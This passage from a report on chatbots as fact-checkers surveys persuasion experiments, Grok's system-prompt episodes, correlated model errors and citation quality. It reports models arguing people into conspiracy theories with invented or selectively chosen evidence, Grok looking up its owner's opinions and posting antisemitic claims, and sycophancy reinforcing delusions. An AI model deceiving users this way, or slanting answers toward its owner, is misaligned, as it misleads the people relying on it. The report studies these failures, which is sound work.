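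The chatbots' political slant made little difference. Most participants noticed it but generally followed both chatbots. The main exception was in the first experiment, where correct verdicts on true headlines far from a participant's politics raised trust less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant. On X, by contrast, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to fact-checks that carried Grok's name, so a familiar brand may provoke more partisanship than an unknown chatbot. Still, when He and colleagues let people choose a chatbot, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

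### Why the results differ

He and his colleagues suggest three reasons why their chatbots helped when ChatGPT's checks had not. Their chatbots could search the web and had instructions designed for fact-checking, their headlines were more recent, and participants could ask questions instead of reading a screenshot. DeVerna similarly told PsyPost, in *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, that his team had used a single response from a "now outdated" version of ChatGPT.

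The biggest reason is probably how the checkers handled true headlines. In the earlier study, even the human-written checks hardly changed belief in false headlines, and nearly all their benefit came from confirming true ones. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, while the newer chatbots confirmed at least 80%. The lack of conversation seems less important, since the human-written checks were also plain text and worked well.

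That doesn't explain why correct "false" verdicts had a clear effect only in the newer study. Participants in the earlier one could only answer yes or no, which would miss a shift from mild to complete distrust. Some of its headlines were also fairly old, so participants may already have known they were false.

The studies also found different effects from uncertain answers. ChatGPT's vague answers seemed to make false headlines more believable, while the label "Unverifiable" made them less so. The wording may explain this, because "it is possible" sounds closer to a yes than "unverifiable" does. But in one of the newer study's two experiments, "Unverifiable" also lowered trust in true headlines, so using it as a default can do harm.

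### Arguing for a false claim

The chatbots in both studies were meant to give correct answers. A model that can argue people out of a false belief, as in the conspiracy experiments, might also argue them into one if its owner or a user told it to.

In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues had an AI argue for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant had named and was unsure about. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed almost all safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two shifts was well within what chance could produce.

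The standard version of GPT-4o was about as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories (by 11.9 points) as at lowering it (by 12.9), so its safeguards gave little protection. One participant's belief that the government controls people's behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft rose from 49 to 99 during the conversation.

In the first experiment, participants who talked to the AI that promoted conspiracies rated it as more informative, and its arguments as stronger, than participants who talked to the AI that debunked them. Their trust in AI also rose more. A user's sense of having learned something from a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that its answer was right. Debunking did have one advantage, in that it more often produced very large changes in belief. Belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of the debunking group, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for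 the theory.

The fourth experiment used four newer models with their normal safeguards. Three of them promoted conspiracy theories effectively.

| Model | Rise when arguing for (points) | Fall when arguing against (points) | Claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory despite instructions to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. The contrast with the other three models shows that developers can build a capable model that resists such instructions, though all four are from earlier generations than the best models available at the end of 2026.

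Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini but was at least as persuasive, which suggests that a misleading case can persuade people without many false claims. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of its claims for the theory that were false fell to 5.9%, but belief in the theory still rose by 4.6 points. The AI sometimes selected true facts that suggested a false conclusion, or left out the context needed to understand them, so a user who checked every sentence might find nothing false.

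The instruction still cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, and arguments against conspiracy theories remained about as effective as before. In some conversations, the AI tried to support the theory with accurate facts but ended up arguing against it.

### Correcting the damage

At the end of these experiments, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information and had a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebut the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it started. The result was similar with standard GPT-4o, and the participant who had reached 99 finished at 10.

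This shows that people don't hold on to a false belief just because it came from an AI. But the correction came immediately, addressed the exact claims each person had heard, and followed a warning that the AI had misled them. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot at home usually gets no such warning. Even if the chatbot answers correctly the next day, they have to ask again to find out.

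False beliefs may also spread less than these results suggest. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. The share willing to post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a debunking conversation. It rose by less than nine points after a conversation promoting the theory, whichever model was used, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, although nobody in the experiment posted anything.

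### Persuasiveness and accuracy

A developer could make a chatbot less accurate by making it more convincing, without meaning to mislead anyone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 issues. An automated checker then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

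The researchers tried eight ways of persuading people, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best, changing opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. But that instruction made some models less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

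The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training changed opinions by an estimated 15.9 points. They made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of these, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation in the study had 5.6 claims, about one of which was false.

LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) summarises this as a trade-off in which the most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the falsehoods themselves are not what persuades people. Persuasion rose with the total number of claims, but false claims had no detectable extra effect once they accounted for that total. Telling one model to use made-up information also didn't make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage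 points. The most likely explanation is that people respond to a large number of apparent facts, and that models make more mistakes when they try to supply them.

Ordinary updates can also make a chatbot more persuasive but less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Users had no easy way to notice the drop in accuracy, and if anything, a longer and more detailed answer would have looked more reliable.

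A month after talking to GPT-4o in the first of the three experiments, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion. These were opinions about policy, which have no correct answer, so changing them was not in itself an error, but some of the claims that helped change them were false.

### Judging the news without the AI

People might become less dependent on chatbots if using one taught them how to check claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested this over four weeks with 67 people in the United States and Britain. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with GPT-4o, which could search the web, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

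Talking to the AI raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. This was close to a best case, because the researchers had removed the six items that the AI got wrong in testing. But on the new items at the end of the session, participants were 15.3 points less accurate in week four than in week zero. They got worse at recognising fakes, while their accuracy on real news barely changed.

The study gives only weak evidence that the AI eroded people's skills. The best measure of lasting skill is how people did at the start of a session, two weeks after they had last used the AI. That score fell by 6.8 points between week zero and week four, but the estimate was compatible with anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about two. The sharper decline after using the AI may reflect tiredness or a temporary habit of relying on it. The study also had no comparison group that did the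 same tasks without AI, so some of the decline may have come from boredom. There is stronger evidence that three sessions of accurate help did not make people noticeably better judges.

The group's scores gave little sign that participants had learned much, and some could see why. One said the chatbot had checked the sources for them, "so I was fairly passive in this process". Others still felt they had learned a lot. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 894 people in the United States and India that found a similar mismatch. People who got political information from a chatbot felt more confident and better informed than those who read the same material as a list, but their discernment was worse.

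### Asking questions instead of giving answers

A chatbot that asks people to work through the evidence might teach them more than one that gives a verdict. Rani and colleagues found some support for this. Participants whose conversations included guiding questions did slightly worse on fake items while using the AI but better on new ones afterwards (a correlation of 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

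This evidence is weak. The researchers examined many conversational strategies, so a few would appear to work by chance. Guiding questions also correlated more strongly (0.46) with how well people did before talking to the AI in each session. People who were already good at spotting fakes may have had conversations in which the chatbot asked more questions.

Jaidka and colleagues tested a questioning chatbot in a much larger randomised experiment, with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Participants saw genuine photographs with misleading captions, such as an old picture of an Amish parade shared as evidence of new voter registrations. In five steps, the chatbot asked people about the image, the source and the surrounding evidence, then gave its verdict. Other participants got a written explanation, links to sources or no help.

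The researchers scored discernment differently, combining ratings of how truthful and how fake each item seemed, both on a scale from 1 to 5. For a false item, the score is ½[(6 − truthful rating) + fake rating]. Someone who rates a false caption 2 for truthfulness and 4 for fakeness scores ½(4 + 4) = 4. If most of the items are false, people can score well by doubting everything, which they can't do when discernment is measured as the gap between belief in true and false claims.

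Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group scored slightly higher than the group with no help, by about 0.07 points. This was the largest gain of the three methods and the only statistically significant one. All three methods made people slightly less willing to share false claims.

When participants judged items without help a week later, none of the methods had left a lasting benefit. The chatbot group's score had dropped by 0.10 points since the first session, relative to the group that never had help. Jaidka and colleagues interpret this as a real decline, partly because in India it also appeared on claims that people had not discussed with the chatbot. But the overall drop was not quite statistically significant, and losing the initial 0.07-point gain would account for most of it. That would leave the chatbot group only about 0.03 points below the group without help.

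Jaidka and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that a single question-based conversation does not teach a lasting skill. They did not compare their chatbot with one that simply gave its verdict, so the experiment cannot show which style teaches more. Their chatbot also went through all five steps for the user every time. They suggest that a chatbot would teach better if it demonstrated the method once, then left more of the steps to the user on later claims. Neither study tested that kind of practice.

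## When many people depend on the same few checkers

If using a chatbot doesn't teach people to check claims, they will probably keep depending on it. When millions of people depend on the same chatbot, any change its owner makes reaches all of them at once. This happened several times with Grok in 2025.

### How Grok changed

Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, steers Grok partly through a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives with every question. Adding one sentence to it can change Grok's answers for everyone.

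In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and found, in its displayed reasoning, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as Czopek recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). An xAI engineer said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, and that the company removed it once users pointed it out.

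At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody at xAI changed the prompt again. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball, video games and HBO. Musk has promoted this claim, but experts and a South African court have rejected it. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025), computer scientist Jen Golbeck described posting a photo from a dog show and asking "is this true?" Grok responded with a comment about attacks on white farmers. Chatbots' answers normally vary, but Grok kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had written the response into its instructions. Late the next day, xAI confirmed that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

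Golbeck thought that whoever made the change had made a mistake that caused the response to appear far more often than intended. If Grok had given it only to people who asked about South Africa, users would have had much less reason to suspect interference.

The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so the public could review every change. In early July, it added instructions telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims. Another update went live late on 7 July, and over the next 16 hours Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

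The programmer Simon Willison (2026) at first suspected that Grok's published instructions had caused its antisemitic posts. But xAI blamed different instructions, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and called for it to reply to posts "just like a human" (Gold quotes them in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*). Willison found that the first of these was not in the prompts xAI had published. If the company's explanation is right, anyone who studied the published prompts was looking at the wrong text. Willison also quoted the developer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt change could fully explain the posts, because similar changes don't make other companies' models praise Nazis.

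### Grok and Musk's opinions

Grok 4 came out the day after those posts. When Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". The app shows users these searches. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that in another answer on the conflict, 54 of 64 citations referred to Musk's views.

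The system prompt did not mention Musk's opinions. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) suggests that the model looked up Musk's views when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok searched more widely and produced a table of arguments from both sides. xAI later gave much the same explanation and instructed Grok not to base its answers on the beliefs of Musk or xAI. A model can therefore favour its owner without being instructed to. This is probably less of a problem when users ask whether a claim is true, because they aren't asking for Grok's own opinion.

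The New York Times tried to measure the overall effect of xAI's changes by asking Grok 41 political questions through the API, using old system prompts to recreate earlier versions (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, and about a third had moved to the left (FlowingData, 2025).

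Individual answers were easier to change. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates (Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025)). But on 12 July, after several hours of trying to correct Grok through the system prompt, he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025). A system prompt can steer the answers of this underlying model, but it can't change the model itself.

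### One fringe claim in several versions

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, July 2026) shows how hard it is for outsiders to follow such changes. The researchers asked chatbots to rate the scientific reliability of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement began with accepted ideas about why animals help their relatives and extended them to the unsupported conclusion that ethnic groups benefit from keeping their populations distinct. Every model correctly rated two other statements, an uncontroversial one about natural selection and a discredited one about inheritance.

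In November 2025, the "Fast" versions of Grok, which ran the default service on X, rated the ethnic claim 70 to 75 when queried through the API. Grok 3 rated it 30, and the full Grok 4 rated it 24. Most models from other companies rated it between 15 and 36, though two Gemini models rated it 40 and 45. The next table shows how Grok's average ratings changed over time.

| Date | Model | On the web | Through the API |
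|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October – 3 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 33 | 25 |
| 8–11 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 71 | 25 |
| 23–24 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 72 | 75 |
| 14–15 February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.5 | 75 |

In the first round, the web ratings ranged from 10 to 92. About a week later they had settled between 70 and 75, though xAI had not announced a change. Musk had reshared a post about an update to Grok's system prompt on 7 November, but Scarso and colleagues could not establish what caused the shift. The website may have started sending questions to a Fast model, since Grok 4 Fast rated the claim exactly 70 through the API later that month.

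In February, 13 of the 15 ratings given on the web were 0 and the other two were 40 and 42, while the same model still gave 75 through the API. Web versions that reasoned before answering gave moderate ratings, so Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a malfunction.

The study used only one disputed claim, which mixes sound and unsound statements, so a middling rating is not absurd. The prompt also allowed no explanation, which a real user would normally get. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how Grok rates fringe science in general, but good evidence that a chatbot's verdict can change greatly without notice.

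### The case for convergence

Despite such episodes, some writers expect chatbots to bring people closer to a shared and mostly accurate view of the world. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, starts from the death of Renee Good, whom an immigration officer shot while she was driving in Minneapolis. The investor Paul Graham posted about the shooting on X, many of Musk's followers objected, and some of them asked Grok to settle the argument. Grok said Good had not been trying to run the officer over. Matthews found that Claude, GPT and Gemini models gave similar answers.

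He gives two reasons to expect this. Companies train their models on much the same text, and a chatbot that knows little about a user gives nearly everyone the same answer. A social media feed, by contrast, shows each person different posts, chosen to hold that person's attention.

Matthews compares chatbots to American television news, which three networks dominated from the 1950s until cable channels arrived. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of the three newscasts. The networks all wanted the same broad audience and relied heavily on officials, so viewers got similar accounts of events. Matthews acknowledges that this had drawbacks, such as CBS firing the journalist Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South.

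The philosopher Dan Williams published *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* on 3 March 2026, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He thinks social media took influence away from experts and established institutions, and that chatbots "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, 2026). In his view, social media helped populists mainly by exposing voters to opinions that elites had kept out of the mainstream, and only secondarily through fake news.

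Much of the evidence on fact-checking fits this view. Grok rated Republican posts as less accurate even though more Republicans than Democrats were asking it, and chatbots have talked many people out of conspiracy theories. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* adds that chatbots tend to err towards mainstream opinion rather than fringe beliefs. But people can read a verdict and ignore it, and Matthews calls his theory provisional. His main doubt is about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, which has sometimes reinforced delusions in long conversations.

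### Objections

People who agree on the facts may still be wrong. In June 2025, posts claimed that China had sent military cargo planes to help Iran. The X accounts of both Grok and Perplexity wrongly confirmed this, according to an AFP report in Arab News. Anyone who used one bot to check the other would have become more confident in the false claim.

Chatbot owners can also decide what the shared facts are. Matthews replies that even a chatbot trained by Musk's company doesn't reproduce Musk's politics, and the mixed results of the New York Times test support him. Similarly, an analysis cited in The Argument placed Grok 4 slightly further left than Claude. But these results describe a model's general leaning, while the February instruction affected only answers about who spreads misinformation. An owner can protect himself on one subject without changing a model's answers on others.

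Governments also have an interest in what chatbots say. Waight and colleagues found that state-controlled press already affects models' answers in some languages. The Argument describes a 2025 American executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, which gives companies that want federal customers a reason to consider the president's idea of neutrality. If chatbots agreed because of political pressure, it would look to a user much like agreement based on the evidence.

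Chatbots may also slowly weaken the organisations whose work they repeat. The Argument cites a study from early 2026 in which Google's AI summaries reduced clicks to other websites by 38%. Newsrooms with fewer visitors may lose the income that pays for reporting. *Below the Surface* (2026) raises a similar worry about science, where people may see less need for researchers if a plausible answer is always available. The decline in volunteers' Community Notes after Grok arrived on X may be an early example, though its cause is uncertain. Williams's argument assumes that experts and reporters will keep producing the knowledge that chatbots pass on.

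Finally, people may choose a chatbot that suits their politics. Republicans already favoured Grok over Perplexity in 2025, and most participants in the study by He and colleagues picked the chatbot that shared their leaning. The Argument notes that users can also ask a single chatbot for the best case for any position, true or false. It compares this to the printing press, which produced books with conflicting messages but left publishers in control of what appeared. The comparison addresses who controls production, but it is less reassuring about shared beliefs, since readers of conflicting books could remain just as divided.

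### What five checkers are worth

If a user asks several chatbots and goes with the majority, the result depends on whether they make their mistakes independently. Suppose five checkers each judge claims true or false and are right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942

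If five checkers are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five copy one source that is right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time. If they copy that source on half the claims and work independently on the rest, the majority is right about 87% of the time.

| How the checkers work | Majority is right | All five are right when they agree |
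|---|---|---|
| Independently | 94% | 99.9% |
| Copying on half the claims | 87% | 85% |
| Always copying | 80% | 80% |

Copying reduces the reliability of unanimous verdicts even more, as the last column shows. Five independent checkers will almost never make the same mistake, so a unanimous verdict is nearly certain to be right. When they copy on half the claims, they agree much more often, but mostly because they have used the same source. In that case, a user who sees all five agree has only slightly more reason for confidence than someone who asked one.

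### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Real models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, each question had three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

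Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As chatbots improve, a second one may therefore become less useful as a check on the first, although each is right more often. Shared errors also affect research in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

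These figures don't directly show how often chatbots fail together on political claims. People also find some of the wrong options tempting, so part of the agreement comes from the questions. With true or false verdicts, two checkers that are both wrong always agree, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong on the same claim.

A November 2026 study of small models provides a measure closer to this. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports results for 15 models that made rough numerical estimates. Their errors had a correlation of 0.59, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. If *n* answers have errors with an average correlation of *r*, their average is as precise as that of this many independent answers:

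*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

By this formula, 30 answers with a correlation of 0.59 are worth about 1.65 independent ones. Adding more models at the same correlation hardly helps, because the result cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.59, or about 1.7. In the example where five checkers copy on half the claims, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so they are worth about 1.7 independent checkers. The formula applies to averages of numbers and is only a rough guide to majority votes.

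Voting has also disappointed in practice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the others often outvoted it. If 15 models made independent errors, their majority would be right about 95% of the time even if each model were right only 70% of the time. In *SLMJury* (2026), which used small models to judge other models' answers, the best panel of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

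Economists and computer scientists had studied a similar problem in hiring, called algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) is the standard work, and Kim and colleagues cite its finding that monoculture can harm the firms that take part. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Every firm was presumably right to reject some of them, but an applicant whom the models misjudged had few other chances.

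Other work on hiring is more reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on how much a labour market can lose in this way and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. One reason is that firms still have jobs to fill, so if one applicant misses out, another is hired. In fact-checking, when every chatbot gives the same wrong verdict, nobody gains a true belief to offset the error.

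### Five models and 997 claims

*Beyond Benchmarks*, released in July 2026 by Lenz, a company that runs a fact-checking platform, seems to contradict the evidence of shared errors. Five leading models with web search judged 997 claims that users had recently sent to the platform. On 63% of the claims, at least one model chose a different label from the others.

That headline figure exaggerates the disagreement, and it suits a company that offers its own fact-checking. The models had to choose from True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False and False. Their instructions defined True as "accurate" and Mostly True as "largely accurate with minor caveats". Two careful checkers could easily differ over whether a caveat is worth mentioning.

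| Furthest apart that any two models were | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Same label from all five | 37% |
| One label apart | 40% |
| Two labels apart | 12% |
| Three labels apart | 8% |
| True against False | 3% |

All five models were within one label of each other on 77% of the claims. Much of the remaining difference seems to be stylistic. Gemini 3.1 Pro called 60% of the claims True and 7% Mostly True, while Perplexity's Sonar called 32% True and 28% Mostly True. The combined totals are much closer, at 67% and 60%. Each of the five models called between 23% and 28% of the claims False or Mostly False, though not always the same claims.

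The Lenz results therefore give some support to Matthews. A user who tried several models in search of a more agreeable verdict would seldom get the opposite answer, but might well get a softer one. On the 173 political claims, models were at least two labels apart 25% of the time, close to the 23% for all claims.

The study had no answer key, so it cannot show how often the five models were wrong together. If five checkers made independent errors and were each right about 95% of the time, they would all agree on a true or false verdict for about 77% of claims. Less accurate checkers would agree just as often if they relied on the same pages. Lenz's findings and those of Kim and colleagues can therefore both be true.

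### When one source is enough

Engineers call a part a single point of failure if its breakdown stops the whole system. A chatbot becomes one for public knowledge when many people rely on it and nothing else would reveal its mistakes. If one checker that is right 80% of the time serves everybody, it misleads everyone on 20% of claims. If five such checkers with independent errors each serve a fifth of the public, the average person is still wrong on 20% of claims, but everyone is wrong at once on only 0.03%. On nearly every claim, some people have the right answer and can challenge the rest.

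But copying one source isn't always a mistake. In the example with five checkers, an independent majority was right 94% of the time, but checkers that all copied a source that was right 99% of the time would do better. A state election office is the best source for its own registration deadline, and five chatbots that repeat its current page are more useful than five that each work out a date from old news reports. Hardwig's point that it can be rational to rely on someone better informed applies to chatbots as well as to people.

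This kind of trust is reasonable when the source has good access to the evidence and other people can catch its errors. An election office, for example, publishes its rules, and parties, journalists and courts have reasons to object if the rules are wrong. It also helps if the source can't change its answer unnoticed. If an office changes a printed deadline, people can compare it with the earlier version, but the public has no such record of a chatbot's private answers.

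Grok in 2025 met these conditions only in part. Its replies on X were public, which let users catch the changes in February and May, but some of its working instructions were not, even after xAI promised to publish them. The type of claim also matters. An answer about a long-debunked rumour draws on separate checks by many people, even if the user asks only one chatbot. When the claim is about a video posted an hour ago, every chatbot may be relying on the same mistaken report, so asking a second one adds little.

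## What trustworthy checking by a model would require

A user can't tell from a single answer whether a chatbot read the right page or whether its owner recently changed its instructions. Researchers can test for these things, but they first have to decide what a good answer requires. Public broadcasters and Full Fact have both published criteria and tested real chatbots against them.

### How the broadcasters and Full Fact judged answers

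The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested four chatbots in 2025. Staff at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. According to the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the study, 45% of the answers had a significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user.

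The 45% of answers with significant issues includes more than false statements. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports sourcing problems in 31% of answers, and beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports major accuracy issues in 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

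Those products have changed a lot since, so the toolkit is now more useful than the scores. Its criteria are whether an answer is accurate, gives the necessary context, separates opinion from fact and makes clear where its information comes from. It also lists 38 ways answers fail, 14 of them involving sources.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a newer benchmark released in October 2026, Full Fact staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which covers balance and not amplifying misinformation. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report that appears to describe the same test, names the chatbots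 as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. They also credited their sources inconsistently, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

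Twenty-two questions are too few to show how chatbots handle politics in general. Repeating them daily is more valuable because it can catch occasional errors. If a chatbot answers a question incorrectly on 5% of days, a single test has a 95% chance of missing the problem. Seventy daily tests have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.95⁷⁰) of catching it at least once, provided the errors fall on random days.

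These criteria and the failures of recent years suggest eight requirements that outsiders could test.

### Sources that support each statement

A link can make an answer look documented even when the linked page doesn't support it. Researchers measure this by splitting an answer into separate claims and reading the pages cited for each one.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, did this for Google's search summaries. The researchers, from Washington University in St. Louis, sent Google 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got 7,583 summaries. A language model split these into claims and compared 98,020 of them with the cited pages. It found that 11.0% lacked proper support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%. For example, one summary said the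 Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its source said the spacecraft would loop around without entering orbit.

Two people re-examined 100 of the model's judgements and agreed with 98. The larger uncertainty comes from pages on Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, which the researchers could not collect. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%. In political summaries, 93.65% of claims were supported, which is better than average and the best current figure for political answers.

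The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test by the AI company Oumi that roughly agrees with Xu and colleagues' results. Oumi found that the linked pages failed to fully support 56% of correct answers, up from 37% with an older Gemini model. This looks much worse than Xu and colleagues' result because they counted individual claims rather than whole answers, but 58% of the summaries in their data had at least one unsupported claim. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reports Google's objection that the benchmark Oumi used contained errors. That objection applies more to which answers were correct than to whether the links supported them.

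A chatbot could also score well by citing sources only for its safest statements. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's medical summaries, identified 24,060 statements but could score only 12,175 of them against a cited page. Its support rate leaves out the rest, which had no citation or for which a page that might have supported them was unavailable. A fair test therefore has to report both how many statements have a source and how many of those statements are supported by their sources. Grok did poorly on the first measure on X, naming or linking a source in fewer than a third of its verdicts.

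Most users will not check a chatbot's citations themselves. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Good citations still help the users who don't check, because journalists and researchers can follow them and expose mistakes.

### A date on the evidence

A source can support a statement that is no longer true. In the broadcasters' study, Copilot accurately cited a 2023 article for its claim that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. The answer would have passed a test of its citations alone, even though Sweden joined in 2024. A date beside the figure would have warned readers that it might be out of date.

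It can also matter when the chatbot read a page. Xu and colleagues found support for only 48% of claims in climate summaries, mostly because many were about the weather, and the forecasts had changed by the time the researchers collected the pages. Correct claims therefore looked unsupported. Vote counts on election night would cause the same problem.

Researchers can test whether a chatbot's answers are current by asking about facts that changed on a known day. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 93.5% of plain questions of this kind correctly. In another test, in June, about 6% of chatbots' English answers on voting were outdated. Neither test measured how often the chatbots gave a date.

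Rules also differ between places. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, checked models' answers to more than 22,000 questions about public services against the government's website. In an answer to a pregnant woman, the open model Qwen3-32B wrongly listed a maternity grant as available in Scotland. The mistake would have been easier to spot if the answer had named the country its source covered.

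### Calibration and abstention

Calibration and abstention help readers tell a guess from a finding. A checker is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of every 100 verdicts it gives at 80% confidence will be right. Abstention means declining to give a verdict because the evidence is insufficient.

The Brier score is a standard measure of the accuracy of stated probabilities. It is the squared gap between the probability a checker gave its verdict and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. A wrong verdict given at 95% confidence scores (0.95 − 0)², or about 0.90, while one given at 60% scores 0.36.

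| Stated confidence | Cost if right | Cost if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 |

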